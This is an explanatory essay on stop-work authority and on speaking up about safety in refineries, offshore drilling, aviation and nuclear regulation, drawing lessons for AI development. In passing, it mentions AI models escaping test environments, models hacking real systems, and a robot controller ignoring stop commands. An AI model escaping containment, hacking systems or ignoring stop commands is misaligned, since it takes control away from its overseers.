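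Changes over time are also hard to interpret. Before 1998, the line in Kentucky ran only 90–93% of the time. Toyota then added 20 stations to a line of 280 to 290, mainly to reduce strain injuries, and the figure rose to 96–97%. Each worker had less to do in each cycle, so fewer of them made mistakes or fell behind. The increase depended on extra staff, and the plant's managers knew that they would eventually have to run the line without them.

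A target for the number of pulls can make that number less informative. Virginia Mason's goal of 1,000 alerts a month may encourage nervous employees to report, but staff could also meet it by reporting more minor problems, such as loose stair treads. Comparing the problems people report with those found later would be more useful, because each fault an inspector finds in a finished car is one that nobody stopped at the station. Lean Blog suggests that managers also ask whether anyone has used the cord in the past month, and what happened to that person afterwards.

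## Stop-work authority and the right to refuse dangerous work

Workers in hazardous industries such as oil drilling and refining have two powers to stop dangerous work, and people often confuse them. The right to refuse covers only a worker's own labour. Stop-work authority is a formal rule that lets workers halt any task they believe is dangerous, even if other people are doing it. For example, a welder who smells gas can stop welding under the right to refuse, but needs stop-work authority to make the other welders stop.

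### The guard screen at Whirlpool

The leading U.S. case on refusal is the Supreme Court's *Whirlpool Corp. v. Marshall* (1980). At Whirlpool's appliance factory in Marion, Ohio, overhead conveyors carried parts, and a wire-mesh screen 20 feet above the floor caught any that fell. Maintenance workers cleared the screen, usually standing on its iron frame but sometimes on the mesh. Several had fallen partly through, and one had dropped to the floor and survived. On 28 June 1974, another fell through and died.

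The company then forbade workers to step on the screen or its frame. Two maintenance workers, Virgil Deemer and Thomas Cornwell, told the maintenance superintendent that they still thought the screen was unsafe. On 9 July they asked the plant's safety director how to reach the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety agency. He told them, but added that they "had better stop and think" about what they were doing. Deemer called OSHA that day. The next night their foreman ordered them to do their usual work on an old section of the screen, apparently against the company's new rule. They refused, and Whirlpool sent them home without pay for the last six hours of the shift and put written reprimands in their files.

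The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 forbids employers to punish workers for using their rights under the Act, but it doesn't mention a right to refuse work. The Secretary of Labor had added that right by regulation. Whirlpool argued that Congress had already rejected such a right when it dropped one proposal to let workers avoid toxic hazards on full pay and another to let labour officials shut down plants.

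The justices unanimously upheld the regulation. They reasoned that Congress meant the Act to prevent deaths, and that inspectors can't be in every workplace at all times. They also thought the regulation much milder than the proposals Congress had dropped. It lets workers keep themselves out of danger, but it doesn't let them order the employer to fix the hazard or clear other people from the area. It would not have stopped the foreman from sending two other men onto the screen that night. The justices left open whether Whirlpool owed Deemer and Cornwell their six hours' pay.

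### What a worker must show

The regulation, 29 C.F.R. 1977.12(b)(2), is an exception to the general position that workers may not walk off the job over unsafe conditions. Garrahan (2016), in *Clarification of the Work Refusal Standard under 29 CFR 1977.12(b)(2)*, a memo to OSHA's regional staff, lists five conditions. A worker must meet all of them:

1. The worker fears death or serious injury, and a reasonable person in the same position would also see a real danger.
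2. The worker refuses in good faith, because of that fear and not as a pretext for something else.
3. The worker has no reasonable alternative, such as a different task or an easy way to do the same task more safely.
4. There is too little time to get the danger removed through OSHA's normal procedures.
5. Where possible, the worker has asked the employer to correct the danger, and the employer has not done so.

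OSHA's own staff have trouble applying the refusal rule. In one of Garrahan's examples, an employer told a labourer to drive a forklift, which he said he had never been trained to do, and fired him about ten minutes after he refused. Staff dismissed his complaint because he had not called OSHA, without asking whether he had time to. In fiscal year 2014, about 22% of the cases that the agency's review bodies discussed involved a possible misapplication of the rule.

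The official texts also differ on how close the danger must be. The justices wrote of an "imminent" risk, and OSHA's *Workers' Right to Refuse Dangerous Work*, a page for the public, says workers must genuinely believe that an imminent danger exists. Garrahan wrote in a checklist for investigators that the risk need not be imminent. A worker has to settle such questions on the spot, and if a court later finds the refusal unreasonable, the employer may discipline or fire them.

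OSHA closed 165 complaints in 2014 and 138 in 2015 because the refusal did not qualify. These made up under 4% of the complaints it closed under this part of the Act. The figures don't include workers who did the dangerous job because they weren't sure of their rights.

A worker whose refusal fails the test may still have a legal claim. The law separately protects workers who complain about a hazard to their employer or to OSHA, so it is usually safer to complain before refusing. The justices also pointed out that a different labour law protects employees who strike over safety.

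### Who may halt a drilling rig

On 20 April 2010, the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico, exploded, killing eleven crew members. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Explosion, Fire, Sinking* (2011) covers the two days before the rig sank. After the explosion, one of the crew's few remaining options was to disconnect the rig from the well.

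An installation manager was in charge of the rig while it was attached to a well, and the ship's captain was in charge when it was moving or in an emergency. Professional Mariner, a trade magazine, quotes the investigators' finding that nobody transferred command when the explosions began, and that the captain asked the manager for permission to disconnect. *Chaos described as BP hearings resume* (Los Angeles Times, 2010) reports testimony that crew members were meanwhile waiting for an order. A witness at the same hearing acknowledged that the company had no written policy on handing over command. The investigators concluded only that the confusion may have affected the decision to disconnect. Poor maintenance and bypassed alarms also hampered the crew.

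The Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement's *Oil and Gas and Sulphur Operations in the Outer Continental Shelf* (2013) addressed both problems, the power to stop and the confusion over command. The current text is in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations. Section 250.1930 requires operators to give everyone on an offshore facility the authority and the responsibility to stop work, or to decline a task, when they see an imminent danger, which means anything that could reasonably be expected to cause death, serious physical harm or significant environmental harm. The person stopping the work need not be the one at risk, so a cook who sees a crane swinging a load over a busy walkway can stop the lift.

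Anyone told to stop must do so immediately, and the person in charge of the work must make sure it stops in an orderly and safe way. The person who calls the stop doesn't need to know how to do that, so a cook can stop a lift without knowing how to set the load down.

Work may resume when one named person, who holds what the regulation calls ultimate work authority, decides that the danger has passed. Someone must put that decision in writing as soon as practicable. Under section 250.1931, everyone on board must always know who holds this authority, including when it changes hands. If several rigs or platforms are working together, one person must hold it over all of them. In an emergency, that person may take whatever action they judge most effective, so a captain with this authority would not need to ask anyone before disconnecting.

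Under this arrangement, one worried person can stop a job, but only someone more senior can restart it. The weakness is that these two sections do not bar the senior person from also being responsible for keeping the job on schedule.

### Why a refinery has no off switch

Stopping a crane leaves a load hanging in the air, but stopping a refinery unit is harder because it is full of hot, pressurised and often flammable material that may still be reacting. Perez explains that pumps, valves and cooling control the heat, pressure and reactions while the plant is running. If someone cuts the power or closes a valve at the wrong moment, the pressure can burst a vessel, or a reaction can run out of control.

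Engineers plan the order of a plant's shutdown in advance and build several layers of protection. First, an operator responds to an alarm. If that fails and a measurement such as pressure crosses a set limit, an automatic system closes valves in sequence to bring the plant to a safe state. Relief valves and physical containment come after that. Many plants are also wired so that a loss of power or signal triggers the safe state. Attackers can target these systems. In 2017, investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malware designed to reprogram the automatic shutdown system. They found it only because it had accidentally shut the plant down.

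Restarting is dangerous too. In November 2023 a metal tube burst in a heater during the start-up of a renewable diesel unit in Martinez, California. The fire gave one worker third-degree burns over most of his face and body and caused about $350 million in damage, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2025), the federal agency that investigates chemical accidents.

Stopping work can cause the kind of accident it was meant to prevent. Suppose shutting down and restarting each carry a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious accident. Stopping is then safer only if carrying on has more than a 1 in 500 chance of an equally serious one. An experienced operator can at least try to judge that, but a contractor repairing a handrail probably can't. This is the best reason for federal law to assign emergency shutdowns to "qualified operators".

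### The leak at Chevron's Richmond refinery

Chevron's policy went further than federal law by giving everyone the authority to stop work in unsafe conditions. Workers at its refinery in Richmond, California, had used it when a colleague skipped a step in a procedure or lacked the right protective equipment. On 6 August 2012 a pipe carrying hot, flammable liquid from the crude oil unit began to leak. The unit kept running while workers removed insulation from the pipe. The pipe then ruptured, and the liquid caught fire. Six employees suffered minor injuries, and about 15,000 people from the surrounding area sought medical treatment in the following weeks.

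The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Chevron Richmond Refinery Investigation Report* (2015) reports that some of the people at the pipe had been uneasy. Several recommended shutting the unit down, but none formally invoked their stop-work authority, and they left the decision to the managers present. One employee told investigators what he did after giving his opinion: "I walked away because I let the head operator handle the decisions". The investigators concluded that stop-work authority works for simple hazards but has serious limits when a leak or a process fault might require a shutdown, because one person then has to contradict a group that is trying to solve the problem together.

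The refinery's decision in 2011 not to replace the pipe, which corrosion had been thinning for years, may have mattered more. An engineer had calculated the minimum safe thickness for a short section near a pump. An inspector misunderstood and applied the figure to the whole line, which then appeared to have years of life left. The two never met to clarify it, and people don't usually think of stopping work over a number in an inspection database.

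California rewrote its refinery safety rule after the fire. The text, published by the California Department of Industrial Relations, separates three powers. Any employee, including a contractor's, may refuse a task that could reasonably result in death or serious physical harm. Any employee may also recommend that the operator in charge of a unit shut it down, partly or completely. Only the qualified operator in charge may order the shutdown. The employer must keep a record of each recommendation and each shutdown.

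The rule gives the operator clear authority to act without waiting for a manager, which could have made a difference in 2012. It does much less for the employee who gave his opinion and walked away, since it would only have added a record of the recommendation he had already made. The Chemical Safety Board had asked for workers to have more authority, enough to stop work they thought unsafe until the employer resolved the matter or the regulator stepped in, according to its *Status Change Summary* on the recommendation. The United Steelworkers union also takes a broader view. *Bargaining for Stop Work Authority to Prevent Injuries and Save Lives* (Sallman and Engler, 2022) defines the authority as a right to stop unsafe processes as well as unsafe work.

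The danger of an abrupt shutdown is a good reason to let only trained operators carry out a shutdown, but it doesn't fully justify California's choice, because other people could still have the power to require one, as they do offshore. The stronger argument for the rule is that even an orderly shutdown carries some risk, and someone has to weigh that against the risk of continuing.

### Why people with the authority don't use it

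Sometimes the people in control don't recognise the danger. In November 2014, a release of methyl mercaptan, a toxic chemical, killed four workers at DuPont's plant in La Porte, Texas. High-pressure alarms had sounded at 2:51 a.m. The operators blamed a familiar problem, liquid that was mostly water collecting in the vent pipes, but the cause was methyl mercaptan. More authority to stop work would not have helped, because the operators saw no reason to use it.

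A clear rule about when to stop may not be enough either. Pilots are supposed to abandon a landing and go around if their approach is unstable, for example because the plane is too fast. Perez cites a 2017 Flight Safety Foundation study that found they do so in only about 3% of unstable approaches.

Fear of losing work is another obstacle. Australian Unions' *Beneath the surface* (2026) reports an early-2025 survey of 501 offshore oil and gas workers. A quarter felt managers pressured them not to raise safety issues, compared with 16% of workers in general, and 72% worried that raising them could threaten their jobs, compared with 42%. The unions surveyed their own members, and those with complaints may have been more likely to respond, so the true gap could be smaller. The questions were about raising safety issues rather than stopping work, but someone who is afraid to mention a hazard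 is even less likely to halt a rig over one.

*Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?* (Havinga, Bancroft and Rae, 2021) describes three months that one of the researchers spent at a water utility, partly riding along with six repair crews. Workers there often stopped jobs. Operators working alone handed all or part of almost half their jobs to another crew, because the job needed a bigger crew or different tools, would outlast their shift, or would cut off customers' water around dinner time. They didn't have to convince anyone, and they didn't think of these as safety decisions, although the handovers often made the work safer.

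The formal safety procedures rarely led crews to stop work. Crews had to complete checklists before hazardous jobs, and all but one crew said that some items were impossible to meet. They carried on because the next crew would face the same conditions with the same tools. The researcher saw only one stop that matched a checklist requirement, when an operator who hadn't opened the checklist found that a job was beside a railway and needed a rail observer. Unlike the impossible items, this requirement could be met, because the dispatchers could arrange an observer.

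Havinga and colleagues conclude that companies should focus less on assertiveness training and written policies and more on giving workers another way to get the job done. Their evidence comes from ten operators at one company, and most of the stops had little to do with danger. Written policies may still help. In earlier focus groups that they discuss, workers in the liquefied petroleum gas industry found it easier to stop when they could point to a policy as the reason. But companies often ask workers to sign a pledge to stop unsafe work, and can then blame them after an accident for not stopping it.

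The study helps explain why work continued at the Richmond refinery. The water crews kept going when a job was urgent and no other crew was free. At Richmond, no other crew could take over the leak, and the only alternative to carrying on was to shut down the unit.

### An engineer who fears for the public

Suppose a frontier developer tells an engineer to start the last stage of training a new model. Earlier tests suggest the finished model could help someone make a dangerous virus. The engineer refuses, and the company fires them and gives the job to a colleague. The federal right to refuse dangerous work would almost certainly not protect the engineer.

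The regulation covers workers who refuse to expose themselves to a workplace hazard, and the justices in *Whirlpool* described it as a way for employees to avoid grave dangers to "their own safety". This engineer works in a safe office. They could argue that an epidemic might kill them too, but staying away from work would not reduce that risk.

Garrahan's closest example is a worker who had to operate a large machine with many blind spots. He was afraid of hitting pedestrians or coworkers and refused to continue without a lookout. His complaint failed because he did not have a reasonable fear of death or serious injury. Garrahan doesn't explain whether this was because the danger was to other people or because the other operators managed without a lookout. Either reason would count against the engineer, who would usually have colleagues willing to do the work.

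The other conditions fit just as badly. If the model won't be released for two months, the engineer has time to call OSHA. But the law OSHA enforces covers employees' safety at work, so its inspectors could do little about a danger to the public. A reasonable person can see the danger in a screen that people keep falling through, but experts may disagree about what a test of a model's biological knowledge means.

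The law would give much better protection to an engineer who had to stand next to a robot arm whose AI controller had twice failed to respond to the stop command. Like Deemer and Cornwell, the engineer would personally face immediate physical danger.

Even if the refusal succeeded, the colleague could still start the training. The offshore rule would be a better model here because it lets people halt each other's work and covers danger to others. But its definition of danger would need to change. The Hugging Face break-in caused no known physical or environmental harm, so an OpenAI employee with the same stop-work authority as a rig worker might have had no grounds to use it.

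## Raising concerns without punishment in aviation and nuclear power

At the Richmond refinery, workers who wanted a shutdown left the decision to their managers. Airlines had the same problem in the 1970s, when investigators found that junior crew members noticed fatal mistakes but did not get their captains to correct them. Aviation and nuclear power have since built some of the best-documented systems for getting staff to speak up, but both have also had serious failures.

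### Crew resource management

On 28 December 1978, United Airlines Flight 173 was approaching Portland, Oregon, with 189 people on board. As the landing gear came down, the crew felt a thump, and a light that should have confirmed the gear had locked did not come on. The captain circled for about an hour while the crew studied the fault and prepared the passengers for a rough landing. When he planned to circle for another fifteen minutes, the flight engineer warned that this would "really run us low on fuel here". The captain kept circling, and about 25 minutes after the warning the aircraft ran out of fuel and crashed in a suburb, killing ten people.

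The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US air accidents, blamed the captain for failing to monitor the fuel and to respond to his crew's remarks about it. It also found that the first officer and the flight engineer either had not understood how critical the fuel situation was or had not conveyed their concern to him. They had mentioned the fuel more than once, but neither told the captain outright that he had to land before the first engine failed.

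The board recommended that airlines train captains to involve their crews in decisions, and train the rest of the cockpit crew to be assertive. United started a full programme in 1981. Such training became known as crew resource management (CRM), which teaches a crew to use all the information and skill on board. Captains practise asking for objections. Juniors learn a sequence for pressing a concern: get the captain's attention, say you are worried, state the problem, propose an action and ask whether the captain agrees. Using this sequence, the engineer on Flight 173 would have said that the fuel would not last another half hour, proposed landing now and asked for a decision, which is harder for a captain to ignore than a remark about fuel.

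Hastings-Woodhouse cites CRM as a precedent for letting junior staff pause an AI training run. The parallel is loose because CRM leaves the decision with the captain and only makes the captain more likely to hear the warning. A closer precedent is the rule at many airlines that either pilot may call for a go-around, and the pilot who is flying must then abandon the landing.

The training changes how crews behave. *Team Training in the Skies* (Salas and colleagues, 2001) reviewed 58 published accounts of it and found that crews generally liked the training, learned from it and worked together differently afterwards. The review could not establish whether the training had made flying safer. O'Connor and colleagues (2008) combined 16 evaluations and found large effects on attitudes and behaviour, but they too had little evidence about accidents.

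Better studies might not settle the matter, because airline accidents are so rare. Suppose a group of airlines would normally have five accidents in a decade, and has two in the decade after introducing the training. Even if the training had no effect, there would be about a one in eight chance of seeing two or fewer. Aircraft, warning systems and air traffic control also improved over the same decades. Supporters often point to the 1989 crash-landing at Sioux City, Iowa, where 184 of 296 people survived after the aircraft lost its hydraulic controls. The captain, Al Haynes, gave CRM much of the credit, though nobody can know how an untrained crew would have done.

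### The Aviation Safety Reporting System

Crew resource management (CRM) helps only the people on one aircraft. On 1 December 1974, a TWA flight approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

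The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which had aviation experts but no power over licences, took over the reports. NASA still runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System as an independent third party. It receives the reports, removes identifying details and analyses them.

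A pilot, controller, mechanic or anyone else involved in a flight can send NASA a report. The reporter's name and contact details go on a separate strip of the form. NASA's analysts may phone the reporter with questions. They then return the strip, stamped with the date, and keep no copy. They remove names and other identifying details before adding the account to a public database. If a report describes an urgent hazard, such as a misleading runway sign, the analysts alert whoever can fix it.

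Reporters also get some protection from penalties. The FAA will not use a report sent to NASA to punish the person who sent it, as CFI Notebook's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program*, a guide for flight instructors, explains. The FAA may still learn of the mistake in another way, for example from radar. In that case it waives the fine or suspension if the person meets four conditions:

1. The violation was not deliberate.
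2. It did not involve a crime or an accident, or reveal that the person is unqualified.
3. The FAA has not found the person in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
4. The person can prove that they sent NASA a report within ten days, which is why they keep the stamped strip.

Even with the waiver, the FAA may record the violation. A pilot who mishears an instruction and climbs 500 feet too high can keep flying if they report it promptly, but the waiver doesn't cover deliberate violations. NASA passes on reports of crimes and accidents with the names still attached.

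NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System receives more than 10,000 reports in a typical month and has received over 2.3 million in total, according to its newsletter, *CALLBACK*. It has not always had enough staff to process them all fully. Some years ago InvestigateWest, a non-profit newsroom, reported that about ten part-time experts looked at every report within three days but fully processed only 20% of them.

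Report counts don't measure how common each kind of mistake is, because pilots have the most to gain from reporting mistakes that the FAA might catch anyway. The waiver also binds only the FAA, so an airline could still discipline the pilot. Many US airlines therefore run a second programme, in which the company, the union and the FAA review reports together and agree on what to do.

### Just culture in three cases

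The FAA's waiver is an example of just culture, in which people are not punished for honest errors or for reporting problems, but are punished for recklessness and intentional harm. The psychologist James Reason did much to spread the idea in the 1990s, and the European Union wrote it into its aviation reporting law in 2014. A common version distinguishes between honest errors, risky habits and recklessness.

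The first mechanic stopped halfway through the job to help a colleague and forgot the wrench. This is an honest error. A useful check is the substitution test, which is to ask whether another mechanic with the same training could easily have done the same. If so, punishing the first won't prevent the next mistake, but a tray with a marked slot for every tool might.

The second mechanic should have counted the tools after the job but, like everyone else on the night shift, had stopped doing so months ago. Counting takes ten minutes, nothing had ever been missing, and the supervisor praised fast work. The mechanic chose to skip the count but didn't think it was dangerous. The usual response to a risky habit like this is to explain the danger and remove the reason for the shortcut, which here includes talking to the supervisor. Punishing the mechanic instead would teach the rest of the night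 shift to hide the habit. A mechanic who kept skipping the count after the danger had been explained would have much less of an excuse.

The third mechanic counted the tools, saw that a wrench was missing and signed off the engine anyway to go home. This mechanic knew about the danger and ignored it without good reason. That is reckless and deserves discipline, even if an inspector finds the wrench before takeoff.

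All three mechanics left the same wrench in the same place, so the outcome doesn't show how much each is to blame. Yet people judge the same conduct more harshly after a crash than after a near miss. The safety researcher Sidney Dekker argues that where a company draws the line between acceptable and unacceptable conduct matters less than who draws it. The second mechanic is unlikely to report the habit if the supervisor who praised fast work will decide whether it was reckless.

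The same reasoning applies to a person who stops work by mistake. A company shouldn't punish an engineer who halts an AI training run after misreading a graph, because that is an honest error, like a Toyota worker pulling the cord over a false alarm. This protection shouldn't extend to an engineer who halts the run to spite a rival team.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both, a false reading from a single sensor caused software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing had not explained MCAS in the pilots' manual, so the first crew did not know what was pushing the nose down. Crew resource management (CRM) helped little, because no one in the cockpit had the information the captain needed.

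Some people at Boeing had information about the risks of MCAS, an automated flight-control system on the 737 MAX. A House of Representatives committee's 2020 report on the aircraft described a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and judged the result catastrophic. In 2015 a Boeing engineer asked in an email whether the design was vulnerable to the failure of one sensor. It was, but Boeing did not change the design.

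Boeing employees did much of the work of certifying the MAX on the FAA's behalf, while Boeing controlled their pay and promotions. The committee obtained a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39% of respondents had felt undue pressure and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it. In 2024 an expert panel advising the FAA found that Boeing had reorganised this work, but that managers could still retaliate through pay and the order of layoffs.

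In June 2018 Ed Pierson, a senior manager at Boeing's 737 factory, warned the head of the 737 programme that exhausted workers were making mistakes, and recommended stopping the production line. He later told Congress that when he mentioned that the military had stopped work over lesser concerns, the executive replied that the military was not a profit-making organisation. Production continued, although a halt might not have prevented the crashes, since the official investigations mainly blamed the design of MCAS and the crews' lack of information and training. But even as a senior manager with a specific warning, Pierson could only recommend a halt.

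Between the two crashes, pilots also sent reports about the MAX to NASA. One captain called the manual "almost criminally insufficient". In December 2018, FAA analysts estimated that, without a fix, the MAX might have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The FAA let it keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. Because the FAA had already been warned, better protection for the people reporting would probably not have changed the outcome.

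### Nuclear workers and the law

Pilots mostly report their own mistakes, whereas nuclear workers often raise concerns about their employer's decisions. US nuclear law therefore concentrates on preventing retaliation. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, wants every plant to have a "safety-conscious work environment", where staff feel free to raise safety concerns. In its policy statement, the NRC warned that workers may keep quiet if they believe a colleague has suffered for speaking up, which it calls a "chilling effect".

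A chilling effect can occur without retaliation. The NRC's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018), which contains an internal study of reprisal at the agency, gives the example of an employee who repeatedly disagrees with a decision and then has a training course cancelled for an unrelated reason. If the employee takes the cancellation as punishment and the story spreads, others may stop speaking up. A manager may therefore have to explain even an innocent decision carefully.

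Two legal rules support the policy. Under Section 211 of the Energy Reorganization Act, a worker who has lost a job or a promotion for raising a nuclear safety concern has 180 days to complain to the Department of Labor, which can order the employer to rehire them and pay lost wages and damages. The NRC's own regulation, 10 C.F.R. 50.7, forbids the same retaliation. The NRC can fine the company or suspend or revoke its licence, but it can't get the worker's job back. The regulation also bans employment contracts and settlements that would discourage staff from taking concerns to the NRC.

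If a nuclear plant fires a technician for reporting a valve as unsafe, the technician can seek reinstatement from the Department of Labor while the NRC investigates the plant. This holds even if the valve turns out to be fine, because the NRC wants workers to be free to raise concerns "regardless of the merits", according to *Sanctions for Discrimination Against Employees Who Raise Safety Concerns*. The rule also applies outside power companies. In September 1994, the NRC cited a university research reactor in Missouri for discriminating against two employees who had raised concerns.

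### Millstone and Davis-Besse

Speaking up was risky for staff at the Millstone nuclear plant in Connecticut. In 1992 an engineer, George Galatis, found that the plant was moving all of one reactor's fuel into the storage pool at refuelling, sooner after shutdown than the reactor's licence allowed. He pressed the issue inside the company for years, then took it to the NRC, and in March 1996 *Time* put him on its cover. By the end of that month all three of the plant's reactors were shut down.

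NRC reviewers found that Millstone's managers had long been intolerant of dissent, and that the company had mishandled concerns and retaliated against some of the employees who raised them. In October 1996 the NRC ordered the owner, Northeast Utilities, to hire an independent firm to oversee how it treated employees' concerns. The order went further than compensating individual workers, because it let outsiders check whether the rest of the staff now felt able to speak. One reactor restarted in 1998 and another in 1999, but the third never restarted. The NRC also fined the company $2.1 million, a record at the time, but the lost electricity cost the company far more.

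In early 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio discovered that acid leaking through a cracked nozzle had eaten a hole about the size of a football through more than six inches of steel in the reactor's lid. Only a thin stainless steel lining, not designed to bear the load, still held back the pressurised water. The signs had been there for years. Rust had repeatedly clogged air filters near the reactor, and in 2000 staff had photographed rust-coloured deposits on the lid. The company put off a full cleaning and inspection, and later admitted that its managers had focused on production.

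The regulator made a similar trade-off. In 2001, NRC staff wanted the reactor inspected by the end of the year and drafted an order to shut it down. The company asked to wait until its planned refuelling at the end of March, and the NRC and the company compromised on mid-February. The NRC's inspector general later concluded that the cost to the company had heavily influenced the agency.

By late 2003 the company had replaced the lid, but the NRC kept the reactor shut because the company had not done enough to restore its safety culture, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fission Stories #194*. The reactor restarted in March 2004. Stronger protection for whistleblowers would have helped more at Millstone than at Davis-Besse, where managers and inspectors already had much of the evidence but underrated it.

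### How an NRC employee files a Differing Professional Opinion

The NRC also needs its own engineers to object when they think the agency is wrong. They can refuse to endorse a draft, which the agency calls a non-concurrence. Once the NRC has adopted a position, they can file a Differing Professional Opinion, under a procedure that the NRC (2023) sets out in a management directive. Suppose an engineer believes that the agency has approved a pump that would fail in an earthquake:

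1. **Filing.** The engineer normally talks to the managers responsible first. If that fails, the engineer files a form that explains the disagreement, what could happen if the agency does nothing, and how urgent and significant the issue is.
2. **Surrogate.** An engineer who doesn't want to be named can give an unsigned form to a manager who agrees to act as a surrogate and pass messages back and forth. The surrogate knows who the engineer is, since the process excludes fully anonymous opinions. A freedom-of-information request could still expose the engineer.
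3. **Screening.** A programme manager has ten business days to decide with the head of enforcement whether the opinion qualifies, and may then spend ten more trying to settle it informally.
4. **Panel.** Three experts usually review the opinion, including one from a list the engineer may supply. None should have authority over the engineer, and as far as possible none should have helped to form the disputed position. They agree a summary of the issues with the engineer, and they may not consider the engineer's motives or qualifications. They have 75 business days to report.
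5. **Decision.** The head of the office that approved the pump, or a deputy, has 30 business days to decide. The panel's recommendations are not binding.
6. **Appeal.** The engineer has 15 business days to appeal to the NRC's most senior manager, or to the commissioners if the office reports to them. Their decision is final. Contractors may file an opinion but may not appeal.

The directive's targets were 135 business days for a decision and another 77 for an appeal, or about ten months in all. Filing an opinion doesn't suspend the approval of the pump, although senior officials should act sooner if the danger looks immediate. If the engineer loses, they must still do any work the decision assigns them.

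Hastings-Woodhouse recommends this process as a model for a government-run AI project because the process has to resolve a dispute, whereas some government dissent channels only tell leadership that one exists. The engineer gets a reasoned answer from someone who has read an independent review. The main weakness is that this person runs the office whose decision is in dispute.

Panels do sometimes agree with the employee. In 2017 NRC inspectors cited the Cooper plant in Nebraska for five violations, and an employee objected that this was too strict because the plant had broken no rule. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Obstruction of Injustice*, a panel found that the NRC had lacked justification for the citations.

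In March 2026 the NRC cut its target for deciding a differing opinion from 135 business days to between 11 and 21, according to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026). Reviewers now work on nothing else until they finish, and a new screening tool ranks each opinion by safety significance. Mike King, the agency's executive director for operations, said that many past disputes had dragged on despite being "not all that safety significant".

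A faster answer is valuable if the pump is dangerous. But the panel alone used to have 75 days, and it is unclear whether 21 days is enough to review a complex issue thoroughly. The NRC's two trials took an average of 7.5 days, but both were non-concurrences. Screening is also risky because the engineer and the agency may disagree about how significant the issue is, and a low ranking would settle much of that disagreement before the review begins.

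### Whether NRC staff trust the process

King told Nuclear News that staff formally object about ten times a year or fewer, although the agency makes thousands of decisions. The low number could mean that staff settle most problems informally or that they keep quiet, as workers at Ford's Dearborn plant did.

The surveys suggest that fear is part of the explanation. Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014) describes a survey of employees who had formally objected. Three quarters reported poor performance reviews afterwards, 63% felt excluded from work activities, and only 32% thought the agency had fully considered their views before deciding. The inspector general's office confirmed several of the claims about reviews. Employees whose objections failed may be quicker to see a bad review as retaliation, so the true rate could be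 lower than these figures suggest.

Staff who had not objected were wary too. *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment* (Lochbaum, 2018) reports that in a 2015 agency-wide survey, 68% said they could raise any concern without fear of retaliation, and 64% thought people could take the truth up the chain of command without fear of reprisal. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Safety Culture* cites survey results in which only 15% of staff were willing to raise a safety concern through a Differing Professional Opinion, though some of the rest may just have preferred to talk to their manager.

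The NRC's internal study of reprisal concluded that the data did not conclusively establish a "chilled work environment". Lochbaum, a nuclear engineer then at the Union of Concerned Scientists, replied that the agency met its own definition of one, which requires only that more than one person believes speaking up will bring reprisal or that managers discourage it. He is right about the definition, but almost any organisation of 3,000 people would meet it. The survey percentages are more informative, and they are poor for an agency that expects better from the plants it regulates.

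The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Safety Culture and Climate Survey* (2020), which 2,132 employees completed in February 2020, found that scores had fallen since 2015 in every category it could compare. Opinions of the procedures for dissent fell less than most, but employees who were not supervisors rated them well below the agency average. One of the largest declines since 2012 was in confidence that managers properly resolve reported safety issues, and losing that confidence can lead employees to stop reporting even if they don't fear punishment.

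These surveys predate major changes at the agency. In June 2025 President Trump fired an NRC commissioner, Christopher Hanson, who had spoken out about the importance of the agency's independence, ProPublica reported. *How the NRC lost its independence* (Camacho, 2026) reports that the White House now reviews all of the NRC's draft rules. Another commissioner, Bradley Crowell, told senators in May 2026 that the agency had lost 510 employees in 16 months and hired 59 (*US Nuclear Regulators Show Concern Over Staffing Impacts on Work*, Bloomberg Government, 2026). Staff who saw a commissioner lose his job may well be more careful about objecting, and fewer experts remain to serve on panels.

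### What AI development lacks

Aviation and nuclear power protect people who raise concerns in different ways. Aviation receives a huge number of reports, mostly about minor problems, because people can report to an agency that can't punish anyone and because some penalties are waived. Nuclear power relies more on the threat of penalties for employers that retaliate, and the NRC's own process handles a few long technical disputes. Both industries depend on institutions that AI development lacks or is only starting to build.

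One is a regulator with enough technical staff to judge a warning. When Galatis went to the NRC, its engineers could check the plant's refuelling against its licence. They also had standards to apply. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that a reactor design must keep the expected frequency of a large core meltdown below one in 10,000 years, so a dissenting engineer can argue about whether a design meets that limit. Developers and governments have not agreed on a comparable limit for AI. The UK's AI Security Institute has specialists who test models, but it doesn't license those models. Expertise alone is not enough, since the FAA and the NRC both had experts and each still let a dangerous machine keep running.

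Aviation and nuclear regulators can also withdraw a licence. The FAA grounded the MAX for 20 months, and the NRC kept Davis-Besse shut for two years. Shutdowns like these are expensive, which gives managers a financial reason to listen to a worried employee early. A US company needs no licence to train or release an AI model, so an agency that receives a warning has no licence it can suspend.

The FAA's waiver is a poor model for AI engineers because they don't need a personal licence. It helps pilots because they fear suspension by the government, which can promise not to suspend them. AI engineers are more likely to fear their employer, so the protection in section 211 would be more useful to them. AI companies' internal reporting channels can't replace that protection, because the companies run them.

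AI developers also lack a full shared record of incidents. A developer today may not know that a rival's model has escaped from a similar test, just as the TWA crew in 1974 didn't know about United's near miss. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each chose what to publish, and when, about their models hacking real systems. California now requires large developers to report certain critical incidents to the state, but the requirement doesn't cover lesser mistakes, and NASA's database is useful because it contains thousands of those.

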